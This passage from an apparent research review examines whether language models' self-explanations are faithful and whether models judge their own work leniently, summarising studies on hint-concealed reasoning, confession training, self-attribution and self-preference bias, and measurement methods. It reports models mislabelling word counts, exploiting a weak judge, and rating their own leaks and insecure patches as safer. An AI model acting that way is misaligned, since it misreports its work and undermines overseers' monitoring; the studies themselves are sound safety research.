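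If an argument in a model's explanation is missing from its reasoning, the model did not necessarily invent it, because the reasoning is also generated text and may leave out part of what the model computed. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would not say that option D was false, "to avoid confusion". The model planned to omit an objection to its answer, but the sentence doesn't mention the hint, so Young goes too far in calling it direct evidence that the model planned to conceal its reasoning.

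A model can describe a textbook method it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it reached the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The answer was right and the stated method would have produced it, so someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

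A model can settle on an answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. Young cites *Reasoning Theater* (2026), in which Boppana and colleagues probed models' activations and found that this happened often. The steps written afterward may still be valid arguments for the answer, but the model did not use them to reach it.

### Whether an explanation helps predict other answers

Tests with hints depend on models being easy to mislead, so they reveal less as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

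Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains that his age was a major factor. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and has to guess what the first model will say about a similar but younger patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

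The score is the share of the possible improvement in the predictor's accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 9/30, or 30%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from datasets on subjects such as disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and in most of the datasets the questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Averaged over five predictors, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to scores of 11.0% to 36.5%.

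These are averages. Across the models, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Scores were lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on questions about diabetes, at 42.8%.

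A model whose answers vary by chance can't get a perfect score, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%. Predictors given the model's explanations scored 35.6%, so chance accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

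| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every model family. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. They call it evidence of introspection because the advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which write no hidden reasoning that could have informed their explanations.

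The advantage of a model's own explanations is real but small. Explanations by outsiders provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was available to any competent model that saw the question and the answer. The rest need not come from introspection on a particular decision. If Claude generally gives more weight to chest pain than GPT-5 does, its explanations will tend to stress chest pain, which will help a predictor even if Claude reconstructs each explanation from its general beliefs about heart disease. The researchers also varied whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer, so the scores combine explanations that could have shaped the decision with explanations written after it.

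### Ratings that change with a tool's description

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, reaches a much more negative conclusion. His criterion is that a faithful self-report should stay the same when only the wording around it changes.

Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and cited a new requirement each time. With each action, a model described its current state and rated it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). The model also had a second tool. In one condition, this tool was described as resetting the model's processing to a neutral state and recommended for "elevated processing strain". In the control condition, it only checked the system's status. Neither tool made the task possible, and the models failed in all 200 runs.

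The models' distress ratings changed as follows between using the second tool and the next action.

| | After the "reset" tool | After the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after models used the reset tool. They fell about as much, 1.29 points, when Szeider kept the tool's soothing description but made its reply neutral, so the description seems to have caused most of the effect. He then told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions succeeded and to treat the tools' language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the reset tool, and Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

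The models chose when to use the reset tool, and its description suggested using it under strain, so some ratings may have fallen from a temporary peak. The status tool doesn't fully control for this because its description doesn't link it to strain. However, a temporary peak doesn't explain Opus 4.5's ratings well, because they were still more than 1.3 points lower five actions later.

Szeider gives two interpretations. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief, or the description may have changed something in their processing that they then reported accurately, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. Under either interpretation, the ratings are a bad guide to progress on the task. But under the second, the models reported their state accurately, so the paper's title claims more than the experiment can establish.

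### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

Szeider asked models to describe and rate their state during a task, whereas Mayne and colleagues asked them to explain why they had classified a patient or an employee in a certain way. A model could be poor at reporting its state and reasonably good at explaining its answers.

The two criteria, stability and usefulness for prediction, would also give different results on the same explanations. A model that always said "I weighed all the relevant factors" would pass a test of stability, but its explanations would not help anyone predict its answers. Another model might change part of its explanation in response to an irrelevant phrase, yet its explanations could still improve predictions on average. A combined test could add an irrelevant but suggestive sentence to a patient's description, keep the cases where the diagnosis stayed the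 same, and check whether the stated reasons changed and whether they still helped with prediction.

Neither study shows where an explanation comes from. A model could make accurate predictions by guessing well, as an outside observer might, and its ratings could be unstable because they accurately report an unstable state.

### What would show that an explanation used the real cause

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, considers a model that follows an expert's suggestion and then explains its answer without mentioning the expert. The computation that produced the explanation may have ignored the suggestion and worked backwards from the answer, or it may have used the suggestion without naming it. Because both possibilities can produce the same words, neither the omission nor a larger collection of similar transcripts can show which one occurred.

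Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The researcher then asked each model why it had chosen the option. Qwen3-1.7B attributed its answer to the expert in 1.75% of explanations, Llama-3.2-3B in 0.43% and Qwen3-8B in 6.43%. The 48-token limit on explanations hid a few mentions, but a manual search found only eight that the automatic count had missed among 8,464 explanations.

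Replacing the expert's option in the prompt changes the probabilities of the explanation's first word. But a model can reread the expert's sentence when it explains itself, so this change doesn't show that the explanation used anything from the original decision. Evidence for that has to come from the model's activations, and Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual kinds of evidence are too weak.

One approach is to find a few components of the model that have a large effect on the explanation. The model may need these components to write any fluent text, so an audit should compare them with other components in the same layers that are equally important in general.

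Another approach is to copy activations from the decision into the computation of the explanation and see whether the explanation changes, though almost any foreign activations might change it. In one such experiment, activations from a prompt with an expert's original suggestion changed the explanation by 0.194, and activations from a prompt with a different suggestion changed it by 0.189. The change therefore depended very little on what the expert had suggested.

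A third approach is to decode the expert's option from the activations. This worked in all three models, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. But a model with the expert's sentence in its context can represent the option without using it to write the explanation.

Editing that representation would provide better evidence. Suppose the expert suggested B and the model chose B. Researchers would find the pattern of activations that distinguishes a suggestion of B from a suggestion of C. They would then edit the state left by the decision so that it represented a suggestion of C, while keeping the prompt and the answer fixed. If the explanation used this information, it should shift toward the explanation the model gives when the expert really suggests C.

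The edit must also outperform a strict control. Eftekharizadeh fits a second pattern by the same procedure after scrambling the labels marking which option the expert suggested. This pattern carries no information about the suggestion, so any effect it has comes from the procedure. To meet the standard, the real pattern must have a clear effect, and the scrambled one must reproduce less than half of it, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. Researchers must also check that the two edits were of similar size and choose the method before seeing the test results.

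None of the three models met this standard. In the model with the largest effect, the scrambled pattern reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. The result would have passed a weaker control that used a random pattern with similar geometry. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the numerical criterion on one measure, but the real and scrambled edits differed in size. Another limitation of the design is that when the suggestion changes from B to C, the expert no longer agrees with the answer, so an effect could reflect the disagreement instead of the particular option.

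Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments did not establish a link between the suggestion and the explanation, but does not say that no link exists. The model may have used information in a form that the edits didn't reach. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This claim is too general, since the haggis and bread experiments suggest that some models can use earlier internal states when they judge whether they meant to write a word. Nobody has shown that models do the same when they explain a complicated answer.

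### Rewarding accurate mentions

Researchers can train models to give better explanations without determining where those explanations come from. The danger is that a model learns to satisfy whatever test provides the reward.

In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word only if it had changed the decision. A model might have written shorter explanations to avoid naming the wrong word, or copied so much of the question that the inserted word always appeared. To check for these shortcuts, they tracked the length of explanations and their overlap with the question, and they report that neither shortcut explains the improvement.

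A model can also earn the reward by changing its behaviour instead of its explanation. If it learned to ignore every inserted word and never mention one, it would receive the full reward without getting any better at explaining itself. The reported correlation between influence and mention would then be zero, so this can't fully explain the gains. It is still a reason to report how often the inserted words changed the model's decisions before and after training.

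The trained models also did well on some unfamiliar questions, with a correlation of up to 0.691 on a dataset held out of training. Training on one kind of influence helped much less with another. After training on inserted words, Llama3.1-8B improved somewhat at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. This may be because a randomly inserted word can look out of place. A model could learn to mention odd words, which would help little when the influence was an ordinary opinion. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificial inputs can contain patterns that let a model game a test of faithfulness.

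### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its explanations match its behaviour. They ask the model to describe how it behaves in a type of situation and, separately, put it in such a situation. They then use a scoring procedure to check whether the description fits the behaviour. They can train the model to change the description, the behaviour or both.

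The researchers first tested this with imaginary coins. A model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, training also included the correct bias. For the other 50, the model could produce suitable sequences but could not state the bias accurately. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own sequences for 40 of those 50 coins. On the remaining ten, the R² between the stated bias and the bias in the model's sequences rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model given the correct biases for all the other coins scored 0.62. This is good evidence that the method taught the model something general about reporting its own behaviour, since training never included the correct biases for those ten coins.

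The second test concerned requests that a model might refuse. After training on its descriptions, the model stated rules for when it refuses. With these rules, an outside model's score at predicting the refusals rose from 36% to 92%. Training the model's behaviour to match the rules reduced its failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without making it refuse many more harmless ones.

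An explanation that becomes true because the behaviour changed doesn't show that the model knew anything about its earlier behaviour, though the change may be just what a developer wants. The scoring procedure creates another risk. In the refusal test, copies of a language model judged whether a response complied with the stated rule, and a vague rule such as "I help when it is appropriate" would be easy to comply with. The outside model's better predictions reduce this concern, because a rule that fits every response wouldn't help anyone predict a refusal.

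### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report, called a "confession", after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

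In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and then admitted in its confession that it had not followed the instruction. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

That figure is a share of all cases, so it doesn't measure how often the model failed to confess when it misbehaved. That rate would be about 9% if the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says that the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, and that most of the missed confessions came from confusion about the instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed.

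OpenAI also tested confessions with a judge that was easy to fool, using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this judge in its answers, so the weak judge's scores for them rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. Its confessions still improved, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting a hack is easier than inventing a story that would convince the judge. The result is encouraging, but a model that confessed to everything would also admit all of its failures, so the rate of false confessions matters just as much.

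Confessions mostly report what a model did, and the transcript often contains the evidence. For example, a model can count the words in a sentence and report that there are 14, as any reader could. Explaining why it wrote a sentence of that length is a different task, which the confession training did not test.

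## How believed authorship changes a model's judgement

A model that writes a confession is assessing an answer it has just given. Coding agents also assess their own output when they review their patches, as do assistants when they check whether their next action is safe. Nobody asks these models who produced the work, but they may judge it more leniently if they believe it is their own.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues measured how believed authorship changes a model's judgement in *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026) by having models rate the same piece of work in different parts of a conversation.

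### The same work in three places

Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model rating work more favourably when it appears in an assistant turn than when it appears in a user's message. In the baseline, the model rates a code patch that appears in a user's message in a new conversation. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating.

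The paper reports testing ten models but names eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two of GPT-OSS. None was released after August 2025.

For the correctness task, models wrote patches for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated them from 0 to 10. The benchmark's tests then showed which patches worked. In the baseline, a random working patch by GPT-5 had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating from GPT-5 than a random failing one. That chance fell to 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format, mainly because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones.

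For the risk task, the researchers planted comments in the code that asked for something insecure, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it to rate each patch's risk and decide whether to approve it. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times more likely.

The largest shifts occurred in simulated office work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The researchers excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, so these results cover only cases in which the model accepted the premise. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias in the risk task.

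A 2025 workshop version, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, covered ten models and 4,500 samples. After being forced to click a phishing link, models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. A model can apparently judge its own action more leniently even when the experimenter chose that action for it.

### Telling a model and showing it

The bias in the 2026 experiments depended on where the work appeared and hardly at all on what the prompt said about its author. Khullar and colleagues put the same insecure patch in a fresh prompt and attributed it to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across the three versions. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.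 The two models accepted 44.3% of good corrections to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of the same corrections to a draft by "another AI model".

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports, however, that authorship labels can bias judges in both directions. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude seem to favour itself and Gemini seem to undervalue itself, but both models may have been responding to the names' reputations.

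Placing text under the assistant marker has more effect than stating that the model wrote it, possibly because the marker is part of the format in which the model was trained to respond, while the statement is only a claim in someone else's message. Khullar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The researchers had models rate each other's patches as well as their own. The gap between the baseline and the previous-turn format appeared mainly when a model judged its own patch, and it often disappeared when the patch placed in the judge's turn came from another model. Even a model's own patch was not shown in its full original context, because the researchers had saved the patches and reinserted them without the reasoning that produced them.

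Results were inconsistent when the judge had not written the work. In one set of computer-use scenarios, ratings still shifted even though the judging model had generated none of the actions. But seven of ten models judged prewritten essays more harshly when the essays were presented as their own. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

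One test of genuine authorship found no bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent* also showed four mid-tier models program-verified corrections to either a draft they had written earlier in the conversation or one they were seeing for the first time. The models were no more likely to reject corrections to their own drafts. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the experiment could have missed an effect of up to 13 percentage points. Accepting a specific correction may also be easier than finding the fault unaided, as GPT-5 had to do with its patches.

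### Whether a model's own answers are simply better

Self-preference is a related bias in which a model favours its own answers when comparing them with others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made it prominent in 2024 by linking it to self-recognition. However, a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ratings of the same work, but a study of self-preference compares different answers, so it has to control for quality in some other way.

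One solution is to have several judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

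All eight models favoured their own answers. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which on average ranked its answers between first and second, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth. Counting how often a model ranks its own answers above competitors' can overstate or understate this bias, because the count also depends on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest overall, placing them second on average, so Opus 5 moved them up by only about one place, the most it could. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its answers above only 30.2% of competitors, yet still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

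Naming the authors slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions used for this comparison. The models therefore favoured their own answers even without labels.

This method compares judgements of the same answer, but the judges may apply different standards. If GPT-5.6 Sol's standard for a good medical answer is that it covers every exception, it will write such answers and also rank them highly, whoever wrote them. It could even be right and the other judges wrong. The doctors' review might settle this, but it was incomplete when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

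Another solution is to compare the judge's verdict with an independent one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" score, which stands in for the answer's true quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer. This method is only as reliable as the gold scores, which often come from other language models.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. They looked at questions that the judge had answered wrongly or less well than a competitor, and measured how much probability it gave to its own answer being the better one. They then replaced its answer with one from another model that had also lost to that competitor, and asked again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

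self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 62% when judging them against correct ones. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. Subtracting this baseline leaves a self-preference of 19 percentage points. The same correction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's figure from 35.5% to almost zero. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the correction.

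When Roytburg and colleagues applied the same correction to the news summaries used by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured other models' inferior summaries, by 18 and 23 points on the two datasets. These figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. The correction did not remove the bias everywhere. On MMLU, the remaining bias grew steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest.

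Other results are just as mixed. *A Shared Taste* cites a test by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured their competitors'. The paper's own analysis found that models share a taste for AI-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own. Differences in quality therefore explain much of the early evidence, but some models favour their own answers even when those answers are no better.

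### Style, commitment and shared errors

A judge might favour its own work because it recognises the style. *A Shared Taste* reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half in one study. But *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes an experiment in which self-preference rose when the judge reworded its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. The experimenters think that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with.

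Another explanation is that models favor consistency with what they have already said. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tended to keep an earlier answer when it was visible. When they asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then gave it advice from a fictitious second model, it changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The model wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. In an easier task, when the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

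Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar reluctance to correct errors. He put the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. His measure, the blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the error in the user's turn)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in recovery. The average blind spot for 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models were often able to give the right answer. However, the model meets its own error while continuing a reply and the user's error while answering a new message, and ordinary training examples rarely show an assistant correcting itself partway through a reply. Tsui therefore limits his claim to conversational role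 and does not extend it to authorship.

The third explanation doesn't require a sense of authorship. A model that believes something false will write it and later fail to notice the error. This probably accounts for much of what Roytburg and colleagues removed, since a judge that doesn't know the right answer may accept a wrong one no matter who wrote it. Different models also make the same errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is more common among models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

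To tell the three explanations apart, an experimenter could take two answers with the same mistake, one written by the judge and one by another model. The judge would rate each answer twice, once with the answer placed in a user's message in a fresh conversation and once with it placed in the judge's own earlier turn.

| Explanation | Answers the judge should rate too highly |
|---|---|
| It recognises its own style | Its own answer, in both places |
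| It stays consistent with an earlier commitment | Both answers when they appear in its own turn |
| It shares the writer's error | Both answers, in both places |

*Self-Attribution Bias* comes closest to this design, although it did not match the mistakes. Shared errors can't explain why GPT-5 judged its own patches less accurately in its own turn than in a fresh prompt, because the patches contained the same errors in both. Style alone would have made GPT-5 lenient in the fresh prompt too. Commitment alone should have made judges lenient towards any patch in their own turn, but the effect was usually weak or absent for patches by other models. The explanation that fits best is that a model is lenient towards work that both appears in its own turn and reads like its own.

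Asvin G. and Lindsey similarly found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was most certain about the next word when it had written the text itself and the text carried the assistant label. No one has tested whether this certainty makes a model a more lenient judge.

### Graders that pass a test and fail in use

Developers often test a grader on a fixed set of stored examples. This can miss self-attribution bias, because other models or people may have written the examples. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 0.99 at separating working patches from failing ones in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 in those formats when it rated its own patches. The two results come from different judges, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between the models. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in the fresh prompt, and its drop from that score is better evidence of the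 bias.

Suppose a developer finds that no failing patch in the stored set scores above 6, and lets an agent merge anything it rates 7 or higher. If the agent adds two points to its own failing patches, some of them will be merged. To find this out in advance, the developer would have to test the agent on patches it has just written, in the format it will use in deployment.

Moving the patch to a new conversation avoids most of the problem, but the model has to process the text again. Khullar and colleagues tested only short exchanges, so the size of the bias is unknown in long sessions or after a harness has summarised the conversation.

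A new conversation doesn't remove errors that the writer and grader share. Adding other models as graders helps, but less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

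## Scoring a test and ruling out other explanations

A grader that approves bad patches may be unable to distinguish them from good ones, or it may distinguish them but set too low a standard. Tests of self-attribution have the same ambiguity. The right score separates these two cases, but a test also needs controls to show how the model reached its answers.

### Separating discrimination from bias

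Suppose a model classifies each text in a mixed set as its own or someone else's. The hit rate, H, is the share of its own texts that it classifies as its own. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other texts that it classifies as its own. Balanced accuracy is (H + 1 − F) / 2.

Signal detection theory assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence that the model wrote it. The amount varies from text to text along a bell curve, and the curve for the model's own texts is centred higher than the curve for other texts. The model answers "mine" when the evidence passes a threshold. The measure d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and c is the distance from the midpoint between those centres to the threshold.

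d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. Half of the area is to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the model is biased towards answering "mine", and a positive c means it is biased against it.

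Here are two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Own texts it calls "mine" (H) | 90% | 20% |
| Other texts it calls "mine" (F) | 70% | 5% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | −0.84 |
| z(F) | 0.52 | −1.64 |
| d' | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| c | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.575 |

The models discriminate about equally well but are biased in opposite directions. Either would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 if it moved its threshold to the midpoint, so balanced accuracy understates how well a strongly biased judge can tell texts apart. Ordinary accuracy is far more misleading. If only one text in ten were the model's own, as in Bai and colleagues' test, A would be right 36% of the time and B 87.5%. A user deciding how far to trust the answer "mine" needs to know how often that answer is correct, which in this mixture would be 12.5% of the time for A and 31% for B.

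The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may be false. Publishing H and F lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

A small test often produces a rate of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of "mine" answers for each kind of text and 1 to the number of texts of that kind. A model that classifies ten of its own texts and ten others perfectly then has an H of 10.5/11, an F of 0.5/11 and a d' of 3.38. A perfect score gives a d' of 2.77 with five texts of each kind and 5.16 with a hundred, so corrected values near the maximum are comparable only between tests of the same size. The correction should apply to every model, not just those with rates of 0 or 1.

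Extreme rates also change what d' measures. In the immediate tests by Ranjan and colleagues, the models recognised all of their own words, so any difference in d' came from the words they wrongly claimed. The researchers point out that d' then reflected how cautious a model was rather than how well it told its own words from others.

If a model also rates its confidence, an auditor can compare the rating of each correct answer with that of each wrong one. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with confidence 6 and 4, and two wrong answers with confidence 5 and 2. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four comparisons. That share, 0.75, is the type 2 AUC, for which chance is 0.5. Gamma subtracts the share of comparisons in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Here it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and chance is 0. Gamma ignores ties, so it can be high even for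 a model that gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

Neither measure can be calculated for a model that gets everything right or everything wrong. For this and similar reasons, Ranjan and colleagues could not calculate about 5,190 of 9,600 possible gamma values in their delayed test, so their averages leave out more than half of the data. The measures also don't show whether the stated confidence is realistic. For example, a model that reports 99% confidence when right and 98% when wrong would have a perfect type 2 AUC.

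### Separating memory from guessing

A model may recognize a phrase from earlier in a conversation without being able to identify who wrote it. If the only possible answers are "mine" and "the user's", it has to guess. *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) introduced a family of statistical models that estimate memory and guessing separately. Using them requires a test that includes phrases that were not in the conversation and allows the answer "new".

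Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, describe a later version with four probabilities. A judge recognises an old item with probability D and, having recognised it, remembers its source with probability d. A judge who doesn't recognise an item guesses that it is old with probability b. A judge who has to guess the source picks a particular one, here "mine", with probability g. The model also assumes that the judge recognises a new item as new with probability D. A judge can therefore reach the correct answer about its own words in three ways:

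P("mine" | own words) = Dd + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

The terms stand for remembering the source, recognising the words but guessing the source, and guessing both.

Suppose D is 0.8, d and b are 0.5, and g is 0.25. The judge then correctly attributes 52.5% of its own words and 77.5% of the user's. It remembers both equally well, and the whole gap comes from guessing, though it could be mistaken for better memory of the user's words. The gap remains when only the words the judge calls old are counted, with scores of 58% and 86%. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* warns that this conventional score mixes memory with guessing.

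Guessing can be measured from the judge's answers on new words. This judge would call 10% of the new words old and attribute a quarter of those to itself, so g is 0.25. Subtracting these errors from the scores on old words would not isolate memory, because the size of such a correction also depends on how well the judge recognises items, as *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* explains.

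A test with three kinds of item and three possible answers yields only six independent proportions, too few to estimate every process separately for each source. The simplest version of the model assumes that people recognise items from both sources equally well. That assumption would not hold for Garrison and colleagues' word-pair task, in which participants recognised more of the pairs they had completed themselves. Ranjan and colleagues' lists contained no new words, so we can't tell from their results whether people forgot a pair or only its source.

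These models treat memory as all or nothing, whereas d' assumes graded evidence. In *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* (1994), Batchelder, Riefer and Hu defended their approach against Kinchla's criticism, arguing that it was a good approximation. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later compared the two kinds of model in five experiments and judged both valid for measuring bias. For an auditor, including new items probably matters more than which model to fit.

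### Comparing the model with an outsider

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states, meaning they can know them in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behaviour. The corresponding test for a language model compares it with an outsider that has the same evidence, such as another model given the same transcript.

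Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Looking Inward*, although they asked models what they would do, not what they had done. One question quoted the beginning of a sentence and asked the model to predict the second character of its continuation without writing the continuation out. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer such questions about itself and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

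The training also made the comparison fairer. An outsider that has never seen a model's output may lose because it doesn't know the model's habits. Here the outsider had seen thousands of examples, and adding more barely helped.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training data. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

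The advantage disappeared on a question closer to causal attribution. When the researchers asked whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence Llama's answers, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates the start of its answer and then reads off the feature, which would explain why it succeeds with short outputs and fails with long ones. The simulated answer may differ from the one the model actually wrote if the software happened to pick an unlikely word.

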